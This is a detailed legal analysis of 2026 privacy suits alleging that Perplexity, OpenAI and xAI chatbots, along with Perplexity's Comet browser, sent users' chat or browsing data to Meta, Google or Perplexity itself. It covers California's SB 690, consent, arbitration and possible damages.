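Meta's lawyers appeared in the case on April 24, a week before the dismissal. They may have pointed out the ruling privately, or raised another problem, such as whether users had agreed to the tracking. Noel may also have disliked suing under his own name about his finances, or reached a private agreement with a defendant. No public evidence supports any of these explanations.

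If his lawyers did want a different judge, they could not simply have refiled the suit in San Francisco. The court's local rules prohibit plaintiffs from dismissing and refiling a case to get another judge, and they require anyone who refiles to tell the court about the earlier case. His lawyers could file in state court instead, but the defendants might be able to move the suit back to federal court.

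### What SB 690 changed

California's legislature responded to complaints about CIPA but did not change the provision that Chhabria had criticised. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 690 on September 30, 2026. According to PPC Land's *California lawmakers pass SB 690 cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (2026), the bill passed both houses with no votes against it and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

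The bill was originally much broader. Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* explains that the version introduced in March 2025 would have ended private suits under sections 631 and 632 over technology used for a "commercial business purpose." That exemption would probably have covered the Pixel on Perplexity's website. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill 35–0, but the broad version stalled in the Assembly.

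The final version of SB 690 concerns only section 638.51, which restricts "pen registers." These were originally devices that recorded the numbers someone dialled but not the conversation. Plaintiffs have argued that a website tracker is a pen register because it collects details such as a visitor's IP address, and many judges have accepted this early in a case. Under the new law, only California's attorney general can sue a private business over this kind of tracking on a website or app. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) stresses that the tracking is no more legal than before.

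The law also applies to suits already filed. *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026) puts the cut-off at January 1, 2025. The plaintiffs in *Krzyzek* sued after that date, so they stand to lose the pen-register claim that Illston had allowed, but not their section 631 or ECPA claims.

SB 690 removes a fallback argument for anyone who sues Perplexity again. The pen-register provision covers information about a message other than its contents. Previously, if a judge decided that a chat address was not contents, a plaintiff could still argue that the tracker was a pen register. Now the plaintiff would have to show that the tracker collected contents or rely on laws other than CIPA.

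Newsom wants lawmakers to go further. In his signing message, which WilmerHale quotes, he warned that "overly aggressive litigants" could abuse other old parts of CIPA. Pan and colleagues think he meant section 631. They expect plaintiffs to turn many of their pen-register claims into claims under that section in the meantime, which would put the in-transit question before more judges.

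## Consent, the other claims and the money at stake

Sharing a conversation does not break CIPA's wiretap provision if everyone in the conversation agreed to the sharing. Perplexity could have defeated that claim by showing that users had consented, regardless of when Meta received their questions. Perplexity's privacy policy mentioned advertising partners only in general terms, and guests may never have seen it. Account holders had probably agreed to more, including an arbitration clause that could have kept them out of a class action.

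### What Perplexity told users about sharing

When Noel sued, Perplexity's terms of service dated from January 23, 2026 and its privacy policy from February 5. Intentional Intelligence's *Perplexity.ai Terms and Conditions/Privacy Policy Review* (2026) quotes long extracts from both. A blogger produced the review with an AI prompt and posted it the day before Noel filed.

Perplexity listed "Advertising Partners" among the companies that could receive users' information. It defined them as companies that display ads on its services or "otherwise assist with the delivery of ads," but did not name any. The information it collected included IP addresses, device identifiers and clickstream data, a record of the pages someone visits and the links they click. The policy linked to cookie settings. None of the extracts mentions chat addresses or explains that another company could use one to open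 a conversation.

Noel's proposed class period ended on February 4, the day before this policy took effect. His lawyers probably chose the date so that Perplexity could not use the new wording against the class. If so, the date is poor evidence of when they first examined the trackers. Whether users agreed to the sharing of earlier chats would depend on earlier versions of the policy.

Perplexity also described its practices on a help page, *What data does Perplexity collect about me?*, where Gomez wrote that the company does not share personal information with third parties "except as outlined in our policy." As examples of companies that might receive it, she listed those that send emails, process payments or provide customer support. These examples don't suggest that Meta might receive the address of a chat.

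Perplexity rewrote the policy in July 2026 and renamed it the Privacy Notice. Terms.Law's (2026) automated review of the July 8 version reports that advertising partners could receive identifiers, internet activity and location for targeted advertising, and that visitors could opt out through a cookie pop-up. According to ConductAtlas' *Perplexity AI privacy policy*, an automated log of changes, Perplexity added a statement on July 25 that it does not share queries, prompts or conversation content with advertisers. The log also describes a warning that Incognito mode does not prevent tracking by Perplexity or other companies.

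These changes don't affect Noel's claims, because nobody could have agreed in March to a notice that Perplexity wrote in July. But the new promise about conversation content is unusually specific. If a tracker now sent an advertising company the start of a user's question, Perplexity would have trouble reconciling that with the promise.

### Whether guests could have seen the policy

Noel's lawyers alleged that Perplexity's landing page gave visitors no way to reach its terms or privacy policy. *Perplexity AI faces CIPA class action lawsuit* (Bateman, 2026) reports that they also alleged Perplexity had no consent banner. If both allegations are true, a guest could have asked about a medical diagnosis and left without seeing any mention of advertising.

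The later evidence does not settle this. LeakyLM criticises the chatbots' cookie forms for lacking transparency, but its researchers were in Madrid. European rules require websites to ask visitors before using advertising cookies, so an American visitor may have seen something different. The pop-up in the July notice also does not show that Perplexity had one in March. An archived copy of the American landing page would be much better evidence.

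Even a link at the bottom of the page might not have been enough to bind users to the terms. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* explains that California courts consider whether a website gave people notice of its terms and whether they did something to show agreement. Courts are least likely to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which treat use of the site as agreement. "Clickwrap" terms, which require clicking a button such as "I agree," usually hold up better. Some sites take an approach between the two, stating on the sign-up screen that creating an account means accepting the terms.

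### Whether the wording covered chat addresses

Perplexity could have argued that users who had accepted the policy knew advertising companies would receive data about their activity. Page addresses are an ordinary part of clickstream data, and Meta helps deliver Perplexity's ads on Facebook. The Intentional Intelligence review partly supports this argument, because it concluded before the lawsuit became public that users' queries could reach advertising partners. OpenAI has made a similar argument about ChatGPT's terms and privacy policy, as MediaPost reported in *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

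Noel's lawyers answered that "no reasonable person would have expected" Perplexity to share complete transcripts with companies like Meta and Google (Tom's Guide, *Perplexity's 'incognito mode' is a sham, lawsuit alleges*). A user might accept that Meta learns they visited Perplexity but not expect it to receive the text of their question or a link to the whole chat. The LeakyLM researchers read the policies of Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and found that none clearly told users their conversations went to advertising and tracking services. They objected to broad phrases such as "content you submit" and "business partners."

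The law on consent mostly favours Noel. In *Calhoun v. Google*, a 2024 case about data that the Chrome browser sent to Google, the Ninth Circuit held that consent has to cover the particular practice in dispute, and that judges should ask what a reasonable user, rather than a lawyer, would understand from the company's disclosures. Batt thinks that under CIPA even clicking "I agree" on a generic privacy policy might not count as consent.

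The type of information can also matter. In June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss wiretap claims against an online pharmacy on consent grounds where the claims involved health information, according to *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (Mealey's, 2026). This appears to be the Express Scripts case. If a court took a similar approach to Perplexity, a user who asked about liver cancer would be better protected than one who asked about share buybacks.

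Perplexity's consent argument would have been weakest for guests, who never signed up and whose chats could be opened by anyone with the link. It would have been stronger for account holders if the sign-up screen told them about the terms and policy. Even then, Perplexity would have had to convince a judge that the reference to "Advertising Partners" covered sharing the start of a user's question.

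Incognito users had a further reason not to expect sharing, because Perplexity had described their chats as anonymous and private. A judge would probably give that description more weight than a general sentence in a policy. In a suit over Chrome's Incognito mode, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in 2023 to rule for Google on consent, because Google had never explicitly told users that it collected their data while they used that mode.

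### The arbitration clause and a plaintiff from Utah

Perplexity's terms bar class actions and send most disputes to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. According to Terms.Law (2026), which reviewed the same January terms, a user can opt out of arbitration by writing to Perplexity within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. A user who opts out only of arbitration can go to court but still cannot bring a class action.

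The terms make exceptions for individual small claims, intellectual property disputes and suits that seek only an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). Noel wanted damages for a large group, so none of these exceptions would have kept his whole case in court.

He had a registered account, so once he had to sue under his real name, Perplexity could have checked when he signed up and whether he had opted out, then asked Chhabria to send his claims against it to arbitration. That would probably have ended the class action against Perplexity unless another plaintiff, such as someone who had only used the service as a guest, took his place. Meta and Google were not parties to the terms, and courts only sometimes let outsiders rely on someone else's arbitration clause.

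Noel's lawyers had excluded paying subscribers from the class because different terms applied to them. But the January terms covered both free use and ordinary Pro subscriptions, according to Intentional Intelligence, so excluding subscribers would not have avoided the arbitration clause.

The terms could also have helped Noel, who lives in Utah, because their clause applying California law would support his use of California statutes. But he could not easily rely on that clause while rejecting the arbitration clause in the same document. If he argued that he had never agreed to the terms, he would have needed another reason to use California law.

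Noel had a reasonable argument for applying California law, because all three defendants have their headquarters in California and the alleged sharing probably took place at least partly there. The defendants could have replied that Utah law should protect people in Utah. Applying Utah law would have badly hurt his case, because Utah, like the federal government, generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, and Perplexity was a party and had installed the trackers. The California-only class would have avoided this problem, but Noel didn't belong to it.

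Other lawyers have since treated arbitration as a way to bring these claims. In June 2026, Labaton Keller Sucharow began recruiting Perplexity account holders for individual cases through its page *Did Perplexity AI share your private conversations with third parties?* (2026). The page invites people who used the chatbot while logged in between 2022 and 2025, including Pro subscribers, but not guests, perhaps because the firm doubts that the arbitration clause covers them. It offers "up to $5,000 or up to $10,000," amounts that match the fixed sums in CIPA and ECPA.

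Thousands of individual arbitrations can put almost as much pressure on a company as a class action. Under the consumer rules of the main American arbitration providers, the company pays most of the fees for each case, so it can owe millions of dollars before an arbitrator has decided anything.

### The claims other than wiretapping

Noel's remaining claims did not depend on whether Meta had received a message in transit, so they could have survived even if Chhabria had rejected the wiretap claims for the same reason as in the eating disorder case. Mountain View Voice reports that Noel's lawyers brought many of these remaining claims against Meta and Google as well as Perplexity.

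California's constitution gives people a right to privacy that they can enforce against companies as well as the government. A claim based on this right could cover conduct that wiretap law may not, such as opening a link to a guest's stored chat. But a plaintiff must show a serious invasion of privacy, and judges have dismissed many such claims because they considered the data collection routine commercial behaviour.

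The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) is California's anti-hacking law. Bateman describes the claim under it as alleging that the companies accessed information on users' devices without permission. Such a claim would fit a tracker that stores and reads cookies in someone's browser, whether or not it collects message contents. But only people who have suffered "damage or loss" can sue, and judges disagree about whether losing control of valuable personal data is enough.

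Noel's lawyers tried to show that the data was valuable by writing that Meta refines personal data into something it can sell, just as an oil company turns crude into gasoline. The comparison helps explain how Meta benefited from the data, but Noel would also have had to show what he lost.

The Unfair Competition Law lets people sue over business practices that are unfair or that break another law. Noel's lawyers cited a consumer statute that bars companies from claiming their services have features or benefits they lack. An individual suing under the Unfair Competition Law can get money back or obtain an injunction, but can't collect damages. The individual must also have lost money or property, which Noel would have struggled to show because he had never paid Perplexity.

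Unjust enrichment suits a user who paid nothing better because it is based on what the defendant gained. In its 2020 decision about Facebook buttons, the Ninth Circuit let users seek the profits Facebook had made from their browsing data without showing that they had lost money. But California courts disagree about whether unjust enrichment is a separate claim, and it usually fails if a valid contract covers the same subject. Noel would also have needed a way to estimate what a chat address was worth to Meta.

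Negligence would have given Noel a claim even if Perplexity had exposed chats by accident, because he would have had to prove carelessness instead of intent. But courts usually require more concrete harm than a loss of privacy, and they often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The claim also fitted poorly with his main allegation of a deliberate exchange, although plaintiffs are allowed to argue both at the start of a case.

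### Why the Incognito notice matters most to deceit

To prove deceit, a plaintiff must show that a company knowingly misled people, meant them to act on what it told them, and harmed those who did. Much of Noel's case was about what Perplexity had not told users, but silence is deceit only if the company had a duty to speak, which is often hard to establish.

Noel's lawyers could challenge specific statements Perplexity made about incognito mode. The notice about history and expiry could be accurate and still mislead, because California law also treats a half-truth as deceit if the speaker leaves out a fact that would change its meaning. A user who reads that a chat will disappear in 24 hours might ask about an illness, but might decide differently after learning that Meta would keep the chat's address. Perplexity's promise of "anonymous threads" would have been false if Meta could identify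 the user.

Incognito mode also helps to prove reliance, which is often difficult when the claim rests on a privacy policy that few people read. Someone who turns on Incognito before asking a sensitive question has acted on Perplexity's description of it.

Noel would still have faced serious obstacles. Federal courts require plaintiffs to describe an alleged fraud in detail, including what the defendant told them and when. If he had never used Incognito mode, he could not have claimed that its notice misled him. Meta and Google did not write the notice, so this theory applied mainly to Perplexity. He would also have needed evidence that the sharing continued in Incognito mode. LeakyLM reports that private modes did not stop the sharing, but it makes this statement about four chatbots in general and gives no separate result for Perplexity.

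### What $5,000 per violation could add up to

CIPA's fixed damages do not depend on how much harm a person suffered, so the total grows with the size of the class. It is unclear whether a court would count one violation per user or one per chat. The table shows both totals, assuming for simplicity 10 chats per user.

| Assumed number of users | $5,000 per user | $5,000 per chat |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $500 million | $5 billion |
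| 2.4 million | $12 billion | $120 billion |
| 20 million | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

The largest number is Bateman's figure for Perplexity's monthly users in the United States. The middle number is about 12% of that, roughly California's share of the US population. The actual class could have been larger because it covered three years, or smaller because it excluded paying subscribers and anyone whose information did not reach Meta or Google.

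At $5,000 per user, 4 million users would match Perplexity's $20 billion valuation. Perplexity handled more than 230 million queries a month, according to an older figure in PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026). At $5,000 per query, one month would come to $1.15 trillion, although that total would include queries from paying subscribers and probably from people outside the United States.

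Perplexity's terms cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is higher. For Noel, who had paid nothing, the cap would have been $100. But California law generally does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or violations of law, so the cap would probably not have limited a successful CIPA claim.

Totals like these push defendants to settle because even a small chance of losing is expensive. A 1% chance of owing $12 billion is an expected loss of $120 million, before legal fees and the cost of handing over internal records. The pressure rises sharply if a judge certifies a class. Without a certified class, Perplexity faced one man's CIPA claim for $5,000, or $50,000 if he had 10 affected chats and the court counted each one.

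Plaintiffs also have reasons to accept much less than the full amount. They could lose on consent or the in-transit rule, or fail to get a class certified. A company cannot pay more money than it has, although Meta and Google have far more than Perplexity. Judges can reduce an award that is out of proportion to the wrong. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit told a trial judge to reconsider whether $925 million was unconstitutionally large for about 1.85 million illegal robocalls, even though the law set damages at $500 per call.

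No expert has estimated what Noel's case might have settled for. Dworetzky, writing for Local News Matters, gave the complaint to Perplexity, Claude and ChatGPT and pressed them for settlement figures. The answers were guesses, ranging from $5 million to $150 million. Even $150 million, split among 2.4 million people, would come to $62.50 each before lawyers' fees.

The Chrome Incognito case ended with no payment to the class. The plaintiffs had sought at least $5 billion, also at $5,000 per person, but Gonzalez Rogers refused to certify a class for damages because some users might have known about the data collection and consented to it. In the 2024 settlement, Google agreed to delete or anonymise billions of browsing records and to change what it told users, but people who wanted money had to sue on their own.

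## Later suits against OpenAI and Perplexity

Within two weeks of the end of Noel's case, two ChatGPT users had sued OpenAI with similar allegations about Meta's and Google's trackers. The second suit, *Couture v. OpenAI*, could produce the first ruling on whether people who accept a chatbot's privacy policy have agreed to such tracking. Perplexity's newest case, *Libiran v. Perplexity AI*, concerns its Comet browser, which allegedly reported users' browsing to Perplexity itself.

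### Two suits over ChatGPT

Saje Lim, a California resident, sued OpenAI in the Northern District of California on May 5, 2026. Lim alleged that the Meta Pixel and Google Analytics on ChatGPT's website had sent users' questions and identifying information to Meta and Google without consent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) called the suit one of the first federal cases over the disclosure of what people type into AI chatbots. Lim dropped the suit without prejudice on May 13, according to the newsletter writer p4sc4l in *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*.

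The same day, the law firm Bursor & Fisher sued OpenAI in San Diego on behalf of another user, Amargo Couture. PPC Land (2026) gives the fullest account of her original complaint, which had 36 pages and four counts, far fewer than Noel's. Couture lives in San Diego and used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026, including for questions about her health and finances. She stayed logged in to Facebook and Google in the same browser. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose ChatGPT communications and identifying information went to outside companies, with a subclass for Californians.

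Unlike Noel, Couture did not sue Meta or Google. She accuses OpenAI of helping them eavesdrop, so she still has to show that they did. Because neither company is a party to the case, her lawyers would need subpoenas to get their internal records.

### What the network capture shows

Couture's complaint reproduces requests that a browser sent while someone was using ChatGPT on April 28, 2026. The first went to Google Ads at 6:17 p.m. Eastern time, with a cookie containing the user's Google profile ID. A request sent to Meta 44 seconds later contained the chat title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" and the `c_user` and `fr` cookies, so Meta could connect the topic to a particular Facebook account. The complaint also shows that Google Analytics received the same title.

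This is better evidence than most complaints contain, because it shows a specific part of a chat going to Meta with the user's Facebook ID. Independent researchers also found that ChatGPT's website sent chat titles to Google Analytics when users were logged in to free accounts.

The capture does not show what Meta received from Couture's own chats. The timestamps are in Eastern time and Couture lives in California, so her lawyers probably ran the test. The example is also harmless, like the leaked search for a football jersey that Judge Chhabria thought might be too trivial to sue over. Her questions about health and money would make a stronger case, and she can probably find their titles in her ChatGPT history.

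### Chat topics and whole transcripts

Noel alleged that Meta and Google received complete transcripts of Perplexity chats, including, in Batt's summary, those of guests, account holders and people using Incognito mode. Couture's claim is narrower. If someone asked ChatGPT about a divorce and ChatGPT titled the chat "Dividing Assets in Divorce," Meta would learn the topic and the person's Facebook ID, but not the couple's income, what the person asked next or what ChatGPT answered. Meta could not open the chat, because the chat's address works only for the account's owner unless the owner shares it.

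The narrower claim is easier to prove because Couture's lawyers can point to the title in the request. Noel's theory about guests depended partly on whether Meta had opened the links it received, which only Meta's records could show.

A chat's title can also reveal more than the cut-off questions that researchers found in Perplexity's chat addresses. For example, ChatGPT might title a chat "Liver Cancer Treatment Options," which names the disease, while a Perplexity address could end before the disease is mentioned. A title that summarises a question would probably count as the contents of a message.

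Timing is a bigger problem for Couture. ChatGPT creates the title by summarising the user's question, so OpenAI has already received the question by the time the title exists. Chhabria's reading of CIPA's in-transit condition would probably defeat her claim under section 631. She could argue that the title is a separate message from OpenAI to the user, but the Pixel takes it from a page that the browser has already received. The San Diego court does not have to follow Chhabria, and Couture also sued under section 632, which has no in-transit condition.

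Her federal claim has a different weakness. OpenAI installed the trackers, so its own consent would normally defeat the claim. Her lawyers rely on ECPA's exception for a criminal or tortious purpose, and they cite CIPA violations and invasion of privacy as the wrongs. But the exception requires a wrong separate from the interception, and the alleged CIPA violation is largely the interception itself. The later use of chat topics to build advertising profiles would fit that requirement better.

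### OpenAI's consent defence

In July 2026, OpenAI first asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026), OpenAI argued that Couture had consented by accepting its privacy policy when she created an account and then entering prompts. It cited language telling users that their prompts go to vendors and service providers, and asked for a hearing on October 5.

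Couture amended her complaint before Huff ruled. An amended complaint replaces the original, so OpenAI had to file a new motion, which it did on August 19. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) says Huff tentatively set a new hearing for November 2. The October hearing therefore probably never happened. News coverage up to early December mentions neither a November hearing nor a ruling. Federal judges in San Diego can decide motions without a hearing.

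In her amended complaint, Couture uses OpenAI's marketing to answer the consent argument. She quotes a January report in which OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day, and cites a June report that 200 million people a month ask it about money. Couture alleges that OpenAI encourages people to tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend. She seems to argue that a company cannot invite such confidences and then rely on a general sentence in a privacy policy to share them.

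OpenAI replied in its August motion that the policy applies to every prompt, with no exception for health or budgeting. In the motion, quoted by MediaPost, OpenAI also said its terms and policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. This disclosure is more direct than Perplexity's references to clickstream data and advertising partners because it mentions prompts. Couture also had an account, so OpenAI does not have to explain how a guest could have agreed.

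The argument's weak point is the phrase "vendors and service providers." A service provider normally works for the company that hires it. Google fits that description fairly well if it used chat titles only to give OpenAI statistics about OpenAI's website. But Couture alleges that Meta added the data to its advertising profiles and could use it to help other advertisers. A reasonable user could agree to let OpenAI's contractors handle a prompt without expecting Meta to learn the prompt's topic and use it for advertising.

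On April 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed for the first time in its policy that it shares user information with marketing partners for ad targeting, according to PPC Land. The Super Bowl test had taken place two days earlier, so the new wording could not establish that Couture consented to the sharing of anything she had asked by then. She could cite the change as a sign that the older policy left something out, and OpenAI could answer that making a policy clearer does not prove the old one was inadequate.

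If Huff accepts OpenAI's consent argument in full, Couture's whole case could end without her deciding whether the Pixel intercepted anything in transit. If she finds the policy too vague, the case would probably continue, but OpenAI could raise consent again once there is evidence of what users saw. At this stage she must assume Couture's factual allegations are true, which makes it hard for OpenAI to win on what a reasonable user would have understood.

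OpenAI may also have to defend the same policy language in a suit unrelated to trackers. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The policy's term "service providers" fits hired reviewers better than it fits Meta, though users might still not expect a person to read their chats.

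### The Grok suit and the sign-up screen

OpenAI assumes in its defence that Couture agreed to the policy when she signed up. A judge in a similar case has found that a chatbot's sign-up screen did not bind a user to the company's terms.

Austin Skaggs sued xAI, the developer of Grok, in the Northern District of California on May 14, 2026, the day after Couture filed. He alleged that trackers from Google, Meta and TikTok received each question, the chat's address and the page title. Shopifreaks' *xAI faces a class action* (2026) reports that this allegedly happened even when users opted out of cookies. Another summary, *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok*, reports that allegation specifically about Google. The narrower version matches independent tests, in which Meta and TikTok received Grok chat titles only after the user accepted cookies.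 Users who refused cookies have a strong argument against any claim that they consented.

xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas because its terms required users to sue there. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused in August. Skaggs had created an account and typed questions into Grok's black screen, but he "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause, according to the order quoted in PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. He therefore could not have agreed to it. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that the ruling covered both the sign-up screen and the chat screen.

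Freeman decided only where the case would continue, not whether the tracking was legal. But a company that relies on its privacy policy must also start by showing that its website properly presented the policy, because users cannot otherwise agree to it. The ruling helps Couture only if ChatGPT's sign-up screen had similar faults. OpenAI could distinguish the ruling by showing that its notice was easier to see.

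### How Comet allegedly reported users' browsing

Perplexity launched its Comet browser in July 2025 for subscribers on its highest tier and made it free that October. Comet uses Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, and adds an AI Assistant that can answer questions about the page a user is viewing. Two Californians, Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, sued Perplexity over Comet on November 27, 2026.

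Bot Mutiny's *Class Action Says Perplexity's Comet Browser Sent Page URLs* (2026) describes the alleged process in detail. It depends on two browser extensions, which are add-on programs that Comet installs automatically and Perplexity can update without the user doing anything:

1. When Comet opens, the "Orchestrator Extension" starts watching the tab that the user is looking at.
2. When the user goes to a new page, the Orchestrator passes the page's address to the "Sidecar Extension."
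3. The Sidecar sends the full address to Perplexity's servers, along with two identifiers that Perplexity assigned, a "device-id" and a "visitor-id."
4. This happens again with each new page, until the user starts a conversation with the Assistant in that tab.

An address often contains whatever the person typed into a search box. Someone who looked up a drug's side effects might load this fictional page:

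```
https://search.example/?q=metformin+side+effects
```

Perplexity would then learn that the person behind a particular device ID had searched for side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug. The address of a bank's home page would reveal less, but it could still suggest which bank the person uses.

The plaintiffs' lawyers say the address goes to a part of Perplexity's servers that produces suggestions, apparently so that the Assistant's side panel can offer prompts such as "Summarize this article." They argue that this cannot justify sending the address while the panel is closed, when the user would not see any suggestions. Perplexity could reply that it prepares suggestions in advance so that they appear as soon as the panel opens. Even if that is true, users may not have agreed to have the address sent.

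### The setting that users switched off

According to the complaint, a setting in Comet controls whether the browser may "access your browser history, navigate the web, and interact with sites." It is on by default. Libiran and Martin say they turned it off and never opened the Assistant during the browsing they are suing over, but that Comet kept sending addresses. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) also describes the suit as a dispute over how well the setting works.

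Libiran used Comet for online banking and to research symptoms and medications. Martin used it to research child custody proceedings, legal strategies and medical conditions, and to find her way through the child welfare system.

Perplexity could argue that the setting limits what the Assistant may do, and that sending the address of the current page is different from looking through a user's history. The quoted description leaves some room for that reading. The statements displayed beneath the setting are harder to explain. According to one, users' browsing data, including the websites they visit, "is stored only on your device by default." According to another, Comet sends data to Perplexity "only when necessary to complete your request," but a user who has not opened the Assistant has not made a request of it.

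This makes the alleged promise clearer than the one in Perplexity's Incognito notice, which covered only history and expiry. The Comet statements are about what leaves the user's device, so they were probably false if the browser sent every address to Perplexity.

### Perplexity as the alleged eavesdropper

| | *Noel* | *Couture* | *Libiran* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allegedly received the data | Meta and Google | Meta and Google | Perplexity |
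| What the data was about | Chats with Perplexity | Chats with ChatGPT | Pages visited in Comet |
| What sent it | Trackers on Perplexity's website and app | Trackers on ChatGPT's website | Extensions built into the browser |
| Whose consent would normally defeat the ECPA claim | Perplexity's or the user's | OpenAI's or the user's | The visited website's or the user's |

In Bot Mutiny's account, Libiran and Martin do not allege that Perplexity passed the addresses to Meta, Google or any other company, so their suit does not test whether Perplexity shared chats with advertisers. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, said in 2025 that he wanted to use Comet data for advertising profiles, but Bot Mutiny mentions no allegation that Perplexity used these addresses that way.

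The wiretap claims also differ from Noel's. When Martin read a page about child custody, she was communicating with the website that published it, not with Perplexity, which supplied the browser. The plaintiffs can therefore accuse Perplexity itself of eavesdropping, while Noel could accuse it only of helping Meta and Google eavesdrop.

This greatly strengthens the federal claim. Perplexity could consent to trackers on its own website, but not on behalf of a bank or a medical website. Unless those websites agreed to Comet's reports, which seems unlikely, Perplexity would have to show that the users did. Users who had turned off the relevant setting would have a good argument that they did not agree.

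Courts have let comparable claims proceed. In 2026, Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss wiretap claims against Otter.ai, whose AI software transcribes meetings. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, treats the ruling as a sign of how judges may handle the ChatGPT and Grok suits. The ruling may be more useful to Libiran, because Otter.ai allegedly listened to other people's conversations, whereas OpenAI and xAI were parties to their users' chats. A California federal judge has also let most claims proceed in a long-running case over Chrome's collection of users' data, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*. By then, those plaintiffs were suing only for themselves, after failing to get a class certified.

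Libiran and Martin tried to avoid that problem by proposing a class limited to people who turned the setting off and then browsed without opening the Assistant. Everyone in it would have made the same choice about privacy, which makes it harder for Perplexity to argue that some of them consented. The class is also much smaller than Noel's, and the complaint estimates that it has "many thousands" of members. If 10,000 people each won CIPA's $5,000, Perplexity would owe $50 million.

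A claim under section 631 could still fail on the in-transit condition. Bot Mutiny's account does not specify whether Comet sends an address to Perplexity before, during or after its request to the website. Chhabria also required that an outsider try to understand the message. Perplexity's servers may come closer to meeting this requirement than Meta's filter did, if they use the address to choose suitable prompts. But they would have to do so before the website received the user's request, probably within a fraction of a second.

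Perplexity could also try to move the dispute to arbitration, if its usual terms apply to Comet. The outcome might depend on what Libiran and Martin saw when they installed the browser. Bot Mutiny reports that xAI recently failed to force arbitration in a suit over automatic renewals of its paid subscription, SuperGrok, because the notice on Grok's sign-up page was not conspicuous enough.

Perplexity had not answered the complaint when Bot Mutiny published its account two days after the filing. The complaint does not include independent test results or identify the versions of Comet it describes. Researchers could check the central allegation by turning off the setting, visiting a few pages and recording what the browser sends, if they can still get a version that predates any change Perplexity makes in response to the suit.
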